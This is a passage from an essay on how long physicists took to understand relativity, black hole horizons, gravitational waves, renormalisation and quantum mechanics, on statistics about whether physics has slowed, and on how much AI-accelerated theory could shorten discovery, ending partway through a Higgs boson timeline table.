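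| Renormalisation | 1949, Tomonaga, Schwinger, Feynman and Dyson | 1971, Wilson | 22 years |
| Quantum mechanics | 1927, complete formalism | 1964, Bell's theorem (interpretation still open) | 37 years for Bell |

Unlike the confirmation lags, these gaps had little to do with waiting for instruments.

### Special relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. The Earth's motion through the ether should have affected optical experiments, but nobody could find the effect. In 1895 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained most of these failures by describing moving bodies with an altered time:

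t′ = t − vx/c²

Here v is the body's speed through the ether, x is position along its direction of motion, and c is the speed of light. Lorentz called t′ "local time". *From Drag to Invariance* (2025) describes it as a mathematical device with no physical interpretation in his theory. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) gives him more credit, on the grounds that local time already helped explain why optical experiments did not reveal the Earth's motion. Either way, Lorentz kept a separate "true time" that belonged to the ether. He also assumed that bodies shrink along their direction of motion.

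In 1904 he extended the equations to higher speeds. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré sent him a corrected version in May 1905, according to *Poincaré's Dynamics of the Electron* (2012). In modern notation, the equations for position and time are:

x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

With these, Lorentz could calculate how electric and magnetic fields behave in moving bodies. He could not explain why the same equations should govern non-electrical forces, so he had to assume that they did. *Poincaré, the Dynamics of the Electron, and Relativity* (2017) points out that he also doubted that motion through the ether was completely undetectable.

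Einstein's *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (1905) derived the same transformations from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and light in empty space always travels at c, whatever the speed of its source. The *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* cites his later statement that he knew Lorentz's 1895 work but not the later papers. He must therefore have found the 1904 equations for himself, although people often say that he reinterpreted Lorentz's.

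The crucial step was to ask what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein proposed that two clocks are synchronised if light takes as long to go from the first to the second as it takes to come back. If a rod of length L moves past us at speed v with a clock at each end, then by our clocks a flash from the rear takes L/(c − v) to reach the front and L/(c + v) to return. Someone riding on the rod also measures light travelling at c in both directions, so she must set her clocks differently from ours. Neither setting is more correct, so there is no single true time, and Lorentz's local time is simply the time on her clocks.

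Poincaré had come very close. In a 1904 lecture in St Louis, he explained local time by the exchange of light signals. He also treated Lorentz's result as evidence of a general principle, according to *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026). But he still believed that clocks set this way did not show the true time.

Einstein's version led to new physics because it was about space and time, and so applied to every force. Within months he had derived the equivalence of mass and energy, E = mc². He also found that a clock carried round a closed path comes back behind one that stayed put. From this he concluded that a clock at the equator should run slower than one at a pole, because the Earth's rotation carries it in a circle. This is false at sea level, for a reason he began to see two years later.

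### The equivalence principle: understanding before equations

In 1907 Einstein had the equivalence principle but no field equations. He could already work out some of what the equations would imply.

A box of height h accelerates upwards through empty space at a rate g. A flash of light leaves the floor and takes a time h/c to reach the ceiling. By then the ceiling is moving gh/c faster than the floor was when the flash left. The ceiling is moving away from the light, so the light arrives with its frequency lowered by a fraction gh/c². The equivalence principle equates steady acceleration with uniform gravity, so the same must happen in a box standing on the Earth. Clocks lower down therefore run slower than clocks higher up.

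Over a height of 22.5 metres, the difference in clock rate is about 2.5 parts in a million billion. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured it in a tower at Harvard in 1960. The Earth bulges at the equator, so the clock there also sits higher in the gravitational field and gains back the time it loses through its motion.

The equivalence principle alone could not give Einstein Mercury's orbit or the full bending of starlight. He needed the field equations for those, because observations inside a small box don't show how space curves around a star. Although he had worked with the principle for years, he still misread an important solution of the equations.

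### The horizon as a failure of coordinates

Early in 1916 the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found the exact gravitational field outside a spherical mass. In its usual modern form, the solution is:

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r)c²dt² + dr²/(1 − r_s/r) + r²dΩ²

The quantity ds² measures the separation between two nearby events in spacetime. The coordinate r is a kind of distance from the centre, t is the time on a clock far away, and dΩ is a small angle. The length r_s, now called the Schwarzschild radius, equals 2GM/c², where G is Newton's constant and M is the mass. For the Sun it is about 3 kilometres.

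At r = r_s the first coefficient becomes zero and the second becomes infinite, as if time stopped and space tore there. *A clarification on the debate on "the original Schwarzschild solution"* (2010) reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who studied very dense stars in the 1930s, took this surface for the boundary of a bubble in which time stood still. In 1939 Einstein published a proof that no particle could cross the surface. Schmidt notes in *Schwarzschild and Synge once again* that the proof was wrong.

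Nothing special happens to spacetime at r_s. Only the coordinate t fails there, much as longitude fails at the North Pole. When a walker crosses the pole with an ordinary step, her longitude jumps by 180 degrees.

One way to check whether a singularity is real is to calculate a quantity that does not depend on the coordinates. A standard measure of curvature is 12r_s²/r⁶. At r = r_s it equals 12/r_s⁴, which is finite, but at r = 0 it is infinite. So the centre is a real singularity, and the surface at r_s is not.

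Another check is to measure time by a falling body's own watch. If a body falls from rest, from very far away, towards a black hole with the mass of the Sun, its watch shows that it takes a fifth of a millisecond to get from ten Schwarzschild radii to one. It reaches the centre about seven microseconds later, although it never reaches r_s when time is measured by t.

The cure is to replace t with a time coordinate that follows light inwards:

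cw = ct + r + r_s ln|r/r_s − 1|

Every flash of light travelling straight in keeps the same value of w all the way. In the new coordinates the solution becomes:

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r)c²dw² + 2c dw dr + r²dΩ²

Nothing in this expression is infinite at r_s. It also shows what the surface is. Light always has ds² = 0, so a flash aimed straight outwards obeys:

dr/dw = (c/2)(1 − r_s/r)

Outside r_s this is positive, and the light escapes. At r_s it is zero, so the light stays where it is. Inside it is negative, so even light aimed outwards moves towards the centre. The surface at r_s is therefore a horizon that things can cross only inwards, and you can see this without solving another equation.

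Several people found suitable coordinates long before physicists in general understood the horizon. In the early 1920s Paul Painlevé and Allvar Gullstrand each published a solution that is well behaved at r_s, but they did not realise that it was Schwarzschild's solution in different coordinates, according to *Universal coordinates for Schwarzschild black holes* (2014). In 1924 Arthur Eddington wrote down coordinates of the kind used above to compare Einstein's theory with a rival. *Necessitating Spacetime* (2023) notes that he seems not to have seen that they removed the singularity at r_s. The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître did see this in 1933, when he wrote that the singularity "is not real" (quoted in *Martin David Kruskal*, 2017). In 1939, the year of Einstein's mistaken proof, Howard Robertson covered similar material in lectures in Toronto, according to Gsponer's *More on the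 early interpretation of the Schwarzschild solution*.

David Finkelstein rediscovered Eddington's coordinates in 1958 and recognised the one-way surface. In 1960 Martin Kruskal and George Szekeres independently mapped the complete solution. Its four regions include the familiar exterior, the black hole, and a "white hole" that things can leave but not enter.

The answer was in print for twenty-five years before most physicists took it up. *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) asks why the confusion lasted so long. A likely reason is that hardly anyone needed the answer. Schwarzschild's solution holds only outside the mass, and the Sun's surface is 700,000 kilometres from its centre, so physicists could calculate Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight without considering distances near r_s. They could not say what happens to a star that shrinks inside that radius, but few believed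 that stars shrank that far.

Once physicists understood the horizon, they could ask that question properly. Roger Penrose used Finkelstein's coordinates in 1965 to illustrate his proof that a collapsing star must form a singularity even if it isn't perfectly round. Stephen Hawking's 1974 argument that black holes give off radiation also depends on what happens at the horizon. Finding good coordinates faster would have done little to shorten the delay, because Lemaître had already found some and too few people noticed.

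### Whether gravitational waves carry energy

Confusion between coordinates and physics also held up work on gravitational waves. Einstein derived the waves for weak fields in 1916. In the 1930s he decided they did not exist, until Leopold Infeld and, indirectly, Robertson corrected him, as *On the analogies between gravitational and electromagnetic radiative energy* (2023) recounts. Einstein and Nathan Rosen then published an exact solution for cylindrical waves. Rosen never believed the waves were real, according to *Gravitational Wave for a pedestrian* (2016).

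In 1955 Rosen argued that cylindrical gravitational waves carry no energy, because the usual formula for gravitational energy gave zero. But the result of that formula depends on the choice of coordinates. No better local formula was available because, by the equivalence principle, a freely falling observer feels no gravity where she is, so observers cannot all agree on where the energy is.

About forty speakers from eleven countries met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in January 1957. Felix Pirani described how a passing wave changes the distances between free particles. Richard Feynman turned this into what physicists now call the sticky bead argument:

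1. Two beads sit on a rigid rod and can slide along it with a little friction.
2. A wave arrives and changes the distance between the beads.
3. The forces between the rod's atoms keep its length almost fixed, so the beads rub against it.
4. The rubbing produces heat, and the energy for it must have come from the wave.

*A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) quotes a letter in which Feynman said he was surprised that the "experts" had spent a whole day on the question. The meeting convinced many of them, including Hermann Bondi, who soon published his own version of the argument.

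The bead argument did not settle everything. Bondi pointed out that masses waved about by hand might radiate while two stars in free orbit did not, as *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity* reports. This mattered because only gravity can move large enough masses fast enough to make detectable waves. Peter Bergmann's summary of the meeting left the question open, according to *The Impact Of World War I On Relativity* (2018). Physicists resolved it only after astronomers found a suitable pair of stars in the 1970s, and *Towards detecting gravitational waves* (2021) reports that even this did not end the argument at once. Some philosophers still deny that heat in the beads would prove that the wave transferred energy to them. *On the analogies between gravitational and electromagnetic radiative energy* replies that if a bead gains energy while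 only gravity acts on it, we can legitimately say that the energy came from gravity.

Before 1957, physicists could calculate the speed and shape of weak gravitational waves but could not agree on whether a detector would respond to them. Joseph Weber, who attended the Chapel Hill conference that year, went on to build the first detectors. Theoretical doubt therefore accounts for some of the ninety-nine years between prediction and detection. Resolving it in the 1930s might not have brought detection much closer, though, since nobody had a laser until 1960.

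### Renormalisation

By 1949 physicists could use renormalisation to remove the infinities of QED and make very accurate predictions. Julian Schwinger calculated that the electron's magnetic moment is about 0.116% larger than Dirac's theory predicts, and experiments confirmed this.

Nobody could explain why renormalisation worked. Freeman Dyson recalled in Plus Magazine that Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac and Oppenheimer had all expected the solution to require radically new physics. Renormalisation needed none, so it looked like a trick. Feynman still called it "a dippy process" in his 1985 book *QED*, as quoted in the Physics Forums thread *Renormalization*.

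Physicists confined themselves to renormalisable theories, in which a limited set of measured numbers can absorb all the infinities. Brézin (2014), in *Wilson's renormalization group*, recalls that this was presumably because nobody could calculate with any others. That limitation didn't explain why renormalisable theories should describe nature.

Kenneth Wilson, an American theorist, answered this in work that grew out of his doctoral research at Caltech in the late 1950s. His main inspiration was a 1954 paper in which Murray Gell-Mann and Francis Low showed that the effective strength of electric charge depends on the distance at which one measures it. In 1965 Wilson took a simple model of nuclear particles and kept only a few widely separated ranges of energy. When he solved the highest range and eliminated it, he got the same model with one fewer range and a different coupling (the number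 that sets the strength of a force). Rivat (2021), in *Drawing Scales Apart*, traces this approach to Wilson's habit of treating any problem as if a powerful enough computer could solve it.

Wilson (1982), in *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, describes the general method he had reached by 1971. The method starts with a theory that has a shortest distance, such as the spacing between atoms in a magnet. It averages over the fluctuations at that distance to get a slightly coarser theory with altered couplings, then repeats the process. Most of the possible couplings shrink as the theory gets coarser. In particle physics, a typical non-renormalisable coupling falls with the square of the distance, so at a thousand times the distance it is a million times weaker.

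Only the renormalisable part of a theory has much effect at the distances that experiments reach, whatever happens at extremely short distances. The infinities appear when physicists assume that the theory holds down to zero distance, which it need not do.

Wilson's ideas were hard to accept. Brézin attended the fifteen lectures that Wilson gave at Princeton in 1972. Because QED agrees so well with experiment, he was puzzled by Wilson's claim that it could hold at every distance only if its particles did not interact. He and David Wallace checked whether Wilson's ideas were consistent, were amazed to find that they were, and ended up collaborating with him.

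Before Wilson, theorists could not calculate properly what happens at a critical point, such as the temperature T_c at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Just below it, the magnetism M follows a power law:

M ∝ (T_c − T)^β

Lev Landau's standard theory gave the exponent β as 1/2, but experiments gave about 1/3. Liquids turning into vapour also have the same exponent as many magnets, although their atoms have little in common. Wilson's approach explains this match, because repeated averaging removes the effects of the differences between the atoms. By 1982 theorists had calculated β as 0.325 ± 0.005, and measurements on fluids gave 0.32 ± 0.02. Wilson also used his approach to explain how magnetic impurities affect a metal. In 1974 he formulated the theory of the strong force on a grid of points, a method physicists still use to calculate the masses of particles such as the proton.

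He doesn't deserve credit for everything that came out of the subject. Anatoly Larkin and David Khmelnitskii used the older methods in 1969 to predict how the heat capacity of a certain kind of magnet depends on temperature, with an exponent of 1/3. An experiment in 1975 found 0.34 ± 0.03. The discoverers of asymptotic freedom also worked with Gell-Mann and Low's approach, and Wilson admitted that he should have anticipated their result. Weinberg thought that each approach was better for some problems, as he explained in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*

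### Quantum mechanics

By 1927 physicists could use quantum mechanics to calculate atomic spectra and the scattering of electrons, but they could not say whether a particle has definite properties before anyone measures it. Einstein thought it does. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. Their argument used pairs of particles, now called entangled, whose measured properties stay correlated however far apart they are. Most physicists assumed that no experiment could help settle the dispute.

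John Bell, a Northern Irish physicist at CERN, proved them wrong in 1964. A slightly later version of his argument is the easiest to follow. Two experimenters each receive one particle from an entangled pair, and each chooses between two measurements, with possible results +1 and −1. Suppose that the results are fixed in advance, and that neither experimenter's choice affects the other particle. Call the first particle's two results A and A′, and the second's B and B′. Now consider this combination:

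AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

One bracket must be zero and the other 2 or −2, so the total is always 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages as high as 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments agree with this prediction.

In 1930, anyone competent in quantum mechanics could have calculated the value 2√2 for correlations between entangled particles, but they did not know that the number was interesting. Bell found out while thinking about how to interpret the theory. He wanted to know whether the faster-than-light influences in David Bohm's 1952 theory were unavoidable. Physicists have since used entanglement to design codes whose security rests on Bell's result.

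Bell's theorem narrowed the possible interpretations of quantum mechanics but did not determine which one is correct. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports a survey by the journal *Nature*, which emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics and also invited people at a centenary meeting on Heligoland. The 1,101 respondents were asked for the best interpretation and answered as follows.

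| Interpretation | Central claim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has definite properties only when an observer measures them | 36% |
| Epistemic | The wave function represents information and not reality | 17% |
| Many worlds | The wave function is real, and every outcome happens in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Bohmian | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
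| Spontaneous collapse | The wave function collapses by itself, under a modified Schrödinger equation | 4% |
| Relational | Quantum states describe relations between systems | 4% |

Only 24% thought their favourite interpretation was correct. The rest called it adequate or merely useful. Asked about the wave function, 47% called it a mathematical tool, 36% said it represents reality at least partly, and 8% said it describes our beliefs. People who chose the same interpretation often disagreed about what it meant. Among supporters of Copenhagen, for example, 29% thought the wave function was real and 63% thought it was only information.

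At most about 7% of those invited replied, and people with strong views on interpretation were probably more likely to. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but physicists clearly disagree. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes a similar spread of opinion among 33 specialists in 2011. The disagreement is also unlikely to disappear as older physicists retire, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports a range of views at every career stage in *Nature*'s data.

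### Is understanding only familiarity, or skill in calculation?

Some people doubt that there is anything more to understand about a theory once physicists can calculate with it. On this view, a theory stops seeming strange once physicists have used it long enough, and we mistake that change in feeling for a discovery. David Mermin summed up a related attitude to quantum mechanics as "shut up and calculate". Renato Renner, who works on the foundations of the theory, told Gibney that many researchers seem to take this attitude and that there is nothing wrong with it. "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me," he said.

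Familiarity explains some of the time it took to understand these theories, but not all of it. Brézin remarks that Wilson's ideas now seem nearly obvious to young physicists, who learn them during their training. But in 1939 Einstein had worked with general relativity for as long as anyone, and he was wrong about the horizon. Theorists had used renormalisation for twenty years and still could not explain why fluids and magnets share an exponent.

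Skill in calculation is a better candidate. Finkelstein and Kruskal resolved the confusion about the horizon by calculating, and Wilson thought a computer should be able to solve a properly formulated theory. But physicists usually had the necessary skill long before they understood the theory. Eddington had the algebra for the horizon in 1924 and did not see what it meant. The experts at Chapel Hill could calculate far more about gravitational waves than Feynman's argument required.

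Knowing which calculation to do, and what the answer means, seems to be part of the skill of calculating. This mostly agrees with de Regt, who also defines understanding by what people can do. Wilson meant something similar when he wrote about how well one can understand simple quantum systems. He would start with a rough estimate from the uncertainty principle and leave the computer until last. In a hydrogen atom, squeezing the electron into a radius r takes energy in proportion to 1/r², while electric attraction lowers the energy in proportion to 1/r. The atom settles at the radius where the total is lowest. Squeezing a heavier particle takes less energy, so replacing the electron with one must make the atom smaller. A student who knows this can predict the change at once, whereas someone who only has a program for solving the Schrödinger equation has to run it again.

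By that standard, physicists understand hydrogen very well while disagreeing about what its wave function is. Quantum mechanics is therefore the best case for the sceptics. People have built lasers and transistors without settling the century-old argument about interpretation, and the argument's one great success is Bell's theorem. Most of the interpretations in the table predict the same results in every experiment physicists can now do, although 58% of *Nature*'s respondents expect experiments to help decide between them. Nobody yet knows whether the lack of an agreed interpretation matters for quantum gravity, where physicists have no established equations to fall back on.

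## Surveys and statistics on whether physics has slowed

Physicists rate the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s above later ones, and several statistics also suggest that physics has slowed since then. But none of these studies isolates fundamental physics, and each result could have a cause other than a shortage of discoveries.

### Comparing Nobel discoveries in pairs

In November 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen published a survey of physicists in *The Atlantic* (quoted at length in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*). They showed physicists pairs of prizewinning discoveries, such as the neutron and the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang), and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. The 93 respondents, from the world's top physics departments, judged 1,370 pairs, about fifteen each.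 Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize (Nanopolitan, 2018).

A decade's score is the probability that the respondents would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random discovery from another decade. If they compared a discovery from the 1920s with one from another decade 300 times and chose the 1920s discovery 200 times, the 1920s would score about 67%. Every win for one decade is a loss for another, so the scores must average about 50%. This means one exceptional decade lowers the scores of all the others, even if their discoveries were as good as ever.

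The first decade of the century scored poorly, partly because the early committees also rewarded inventions such as a better light for buoys. The 1910s, 1920s and 1930s scored highest. Scores then fell, although UnHerd's summary mentions a recovery in the 1960s, the decade of quarks and the electroweak theory.

A general preference for older discoveries, which scientists learned about as students and which have had longer to prove their worth, can't fully explain the physicists' choices. Chemists and medical researchers took the same survey and preferred discoveries from the second half of the century, according to *Science is getting harder* by Clancy, who writes about research on innovation. Clancy adds that the number of scientists grew enormously after 1950. With more scientists, the best discovery ought to be more impressive, so even a flat score would suggest that discoveries of a given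 size had become harder to make.

The survey has other weaknesses. If the pairs were spread evenly over the nine decades, each decade's score rests on about 300 comparisons but only about a dozen discoveries, so one or two famous discoveries can change it considerably. The committee awards one physics prize a year, so a decade with fifty great discoveries could look much like a decade with ten. The prize also covers all of physics. One of Clancy's examples of a possible pair includes giant magnetoresistance, an effect that made denser computer disks possible but added nothing to our knowledge of the basic laws.

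### What later prizes add

The series stops at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen explained that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize, too few to score, and took this as a bad sign in itself. Their count looks too low. By 2018 the committee had honoured at least five:

- Bose–Einstein condensation in gases (1995), in which very cold atoms share one quantum state
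- the accelerating expansion of the universe (1998)
- neutrino oscillations (1998), which show that neutrinos have mass
- graphene (2004), a sheet of carbon one atom thick
- gravitational waves (2015)

Eight more prizes have followed.

| Prize | Work honoured | When physicists did it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Theory of the early universe; first planet found around a Sun-like star | From 1965; 1995 |
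| 2020 | Penrose's proof about collapsing stars; the massive object at the centre of our galaxy | 1965; from the 1990s |
| 2021 | Climate models; disordered materials | From the 1960s; about 1980 |
| 2022 | Experiments with entangled photons | 1972 to the 1990s |
| 2023 | Extremely short pulses of light | 1987–2001 |
| 2024 | Artificial neural networks | Mainly the 1980s |
| 2025 | Quantum effects in an electrical circuit | Mid-1980s |
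| 2026 | High-energy neutrinos from space | 2013 |

Five of the eight prizes went at least partly to work done after 1990, so a repeat of the survey could now include the 1990s. The gap that worried Collison and Nielsen was partly due to the delay between doing the work and receiving the prize. However, none of the eight prizes was for a new basic law. Penrose's proof and the photon experiments come closest to the foundations of physics, but they deal with consequences of existing theories, general relativity and quantum mechanics.

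### The growing wait for a prize

*The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee, Santo Fortunato and colleagues, 2014) measured the time from discovery to prize and found the following shares of prizes.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
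| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

They also fitted an exponential curve to the delay. In physics it grew by about 1.2% a year, doubling every 58 years, compared with about 0.8% a year in the other two fields. If the trend continued, the average age of physics laureates would exceed average life expectancy by the end of this century.

Clancy used a different database and counted the papers behind each prize. Before the 1970s, about 90% of those papers had appeared in the twenty years before the award. By 2015, the share was close to 50%. His figures combine physics, chemistry and medicine.

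Becattini and colleagues argue that social changes, such as longer training and longer lives, affect all the sciences alike, so the faster growth of the wait for a Nobel Prize in physics suggests that great discoveries there are becoming rarer. This comparison is weak, since their own figures show that quick awards are now rarer in medicine than in physics. According to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, the average wait in the decade to 2023 was longest in chemistry, at 30 years, and shortest in medicine, at 26.

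The prize rules could lengthen the wait between a discovery and its prize even if physics hasn't slowed. At most three people can share a prize, for at most two discoveries. If physicists made two prizeworthy discoveries every year and the committee honoured one a year, oldest first, then after sixty years it would have reached the discoveries of year thirty. The wait would be thirty years and still growing. Because the committee can't honour the dead, it also has a reason to put elderly candidates first.

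Becattini and colleagues rejected this explanation. They point out that the Nobel committee can still act quickly, as when it awarded the prize for graphene after six years. They also argue that if discoveries had kept coming at the old rate, some recent ones would be as important as relativity, and the committee would be unlikely to delay prizes for those. The second argument is better, but it relies on there being no recent discoveries as important as relativity, and we would know that without measuring any delays.

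Part of the wait for a Nobel Prize is the time it takes to confirm the work by experiment. Peter Higgs and François Englert received their prize 49 years after their 1964 papers, and for the first 48 of those years nobody had detected the Higgs boson. The 2026 prize went to Francis Halzen for his part in IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) dates Halzen's first sketch of the method to 1988 and the first detections to 2013, so he waited 38 years from the sketch and 13 from the detections. Construction lasted from 2004 to 2011, and the finished detector produced the result in less than two years.

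Averages over the whole history of the prize do not show how the delay has changed. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) gives a mean delay of 18.2 years for 217 prizewinning physics papers, but their average publication year is 1954.

### The disruption index

Another approach uses citations to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied it to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For each paper, they looked at later papers that cited it or any of the works in its reference list, and calculated:

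CD = (n_F − n_B)/(n_F + n_B + n_R)

Here n_F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, n_B the number that cite both it and its references, and n_R the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. If 50 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 30 cite only its references, the index is (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. A high value is supposed to mean that the paper made its predecessors unnecessary.

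The average disruption score for papers in the physical sciences, based on citations from the first five years after publication, fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. It fell in every other broad field too. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, but the average fell because the number of other papers grew so much.

The most damaging criticism concerns how the formula treats papers with no recorded references. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't count later papers that cite them, so n_B and n_R are both zero and the paper scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to such entries, which are more common among older papers. Most of these papers do have references, but the database failed to record them.

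The effect can be large. Suppose that 30% of the entries for an early year lack references, and so score 1, while all other papers average 0.02. The overall average is then about 0.31. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 2%, the average drops to 0.04, even though the other papers are no less disruptive. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude these entries. That decline is much smaller than the one they first reported.

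Patent data have a similar problem. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023, revised February 2026) attribute much of the apparent decline in how disruptive patents are to missing citations to older patents. They find that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

Longer reference lists may also push the index down, because they give later papers more room to cite older work. Clancy reports that papers now cite far more works than they used to, and that most of the added citations are to older work. One check by Park and colleagues doesn't use citations and instead looks at whether the vocabulary of papers has become less varied. Clancy also describes related work by Staša Milojević, who counted the distinct topics in paper titles. The number in a sample of 10,000 rose for most of the twentieth century, then levelled off and began to fall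 slightly. These checks are harder to dismiss, but they cover science as a whole rather than physics alone.

The index might be misleading for fundamental physics even with perfect data. Hardly anyone noticed Weinberg's 1967 paper on the electroweak theory until 't Hooft's proof in 1971, so a five-year window covers only the start of the response. Papers that discuss Bell's theorem often also cite the 1935 argument by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that Bell was answering. This lowers Bell's score, even though his theorem transformed the subject.

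### Research productivity

Economists have a more direct measure, but only for things they can count. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity through the equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The best-known case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher must have fallen by about the same factor. The paper also found falling productivity in medical research and in research to improve crop yields. For the whole American economy, Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) reads the paper's data as a roughly 25-fold fall in research productivity over ninety years.

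The result depends on counting progress in percentages. A doubling from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as one from a billion to two billion. If progress were measured by the number of transistors added, productivity would have soared. Percentages are a sensible choice for economists, who want to explain percentage growth in income. Fundamental physics has no obvious equivalent measure, and nobody can say whether general relativity was a 10% or a 1,000% improvement on Newton's theory of gravity.

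None of the cases is from fundamental physics. The number of papers per author is not a useful substitute, because it stayed near two for most of the last century and has recently risen. The surge in physics preprints in 2026 makes paper counts even harder to interpret. Team size is more suggestive. Ernest Rutherford announced the atomic nucleus in 1911 as sole author, whereas the two 2012 papers on the discovery of the Higgs boson had thousands of authors between them. The contrast is slightly unfair, because Rutherford was explaining measurements by Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, but discovering the Higgs boson clearly took far more work.

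### Why physics might have slowed, and where AI could help

Perhaps physicists have already made the easy discoveries. Paul Dirac said that between the wars "even second-rate physicists could make first-rate discoveries", and Feynman compared finding the laws of nature to discovering America, which people can do only once. But Albert Michelson said in 1894 that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles, and relativity and quantum theory followed within about thirty years. If the remaining discoveries are merely harder, AI could help by doing far more work on each one, but it can't help much if very few are left.

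A related explanation is the burden of knowledge. As physicists learn more, each newcomer has to study longer to reach the frontier, or specialise more narrowly and rely on colleagues. This is the difficulty AI seems best suited to relieve, because an LLM has already been trained on much of the literature. The history of physics suggests how useful that could be. Einstein needed Grossmann to find Riemann's geometry for him, and a colleague who knew path integrals well could have saved Weinberg up to four years of waiting for 't Hooft's proof. But knowing the method would not have led Weinberg to apply his theory to the weak force.

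Experiments have also become larger and more expensive. A commenter on Slashdot observes that LIGO uses essentially the same method as the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for the ether with an apparatus about a thousandth the size. AI can help with detector design and data analysis, but new colliders still take decades to build. The recent prizes suggest that this constraint matters a great deal. Physicists still made discoveries when new or much better instruments let them look somewhere new, as with neutrino oscillations, gravitational waves, planets around other stars and IceCube's neutrinos.

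Collison and Nielsen put more weight on institutions. They think science has stayed too focused on established fields, where progress is getting harder, and hope that more new fields will appear. Many scientists also complain that universities and funders reward publishing steadily over taking on risky projects. AI could make it easier to explore an unfashionable idea for a few weeks before committing a career to it. But it could equally make safe papers easier to produce, and the people who hire physicists would still decide which kind of work to reward. The institutional explanation also does not fit the survey well, because chemists and medical researchers work under similar pressures and their fields did not show the same decline.

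The science writer John Horgan argues in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* that physics' past success has made new discoveries harder, which would help explain that difference between fields. The Standard Model and general relativity account for almost every experiment physicists can do, which leaves few clues to anything deeper. Writing in 2014, Horgan counted only one prizewinning discovery of recent decades, the accelerating universe, as a real anomaly. Neutrino mass, whose discovery won the Nobel Prize a year later, is a second, since the original Standard Model gave neutrinos no mass. Two such clues in one decade matter, but physicists in the 1920s found a new puzzle in almost every atomic spectrum they measured.

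AI could search existing data for anomalies that physicists have missed, but it cannot supply measurements at energies no collider reaches. It might help more where the clue is a contradiction between theories, as it was for Einstein in 1907. Quantum gravity is the same kind of puzzle, but without data it is very hard to tell which proposed answer is right.

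## How far faster theory could shorten the whole process

An AI system that did theoretical physics instantly would have cut only about seven years from the forty-eight it took to discover the Higgs boson. This estimate depends only on the historical dates and a formula for how much faster a whole project gets when part of it speeds up.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of a project's total time by a factor s, and that the rest takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) + f/s. The overall speed-up is therefore:

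S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps little if much of a program has to run one step at a time.

If theory takes half the time and AI makes it instantaneous, then f = 0.5, f/s is zero, and the whole project goes only twice as fast. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, S is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Making the same 90% a hundred times faster raises S to about 9.2, and S cannot exceed 10 however fast that part becomes.

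Once s is large, how much the whole process shortens depends almost entirely on f. Because f is a share of calendar time, physicists' estimates of how much of their work is calculation don't measure it. Theorists can spend all day calculating in years when the field is waiting for workers to dig a tunnel for an experiment.

### The Higgs boson as a worked example

Peter Higgs and others published the idea behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the particle in 2012. CERN's *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* dates the physics case for the LHC to 1984 and puts the time to approval at about ten years. The machine started up in 2008, but a fault soon stopped it for about a year. Of the forty-eight years, roughly twenty passed before the physics case, ten between the case and approval, fourteen between approval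 and start-up, and four between start-up and discovery.

| Period | Years | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
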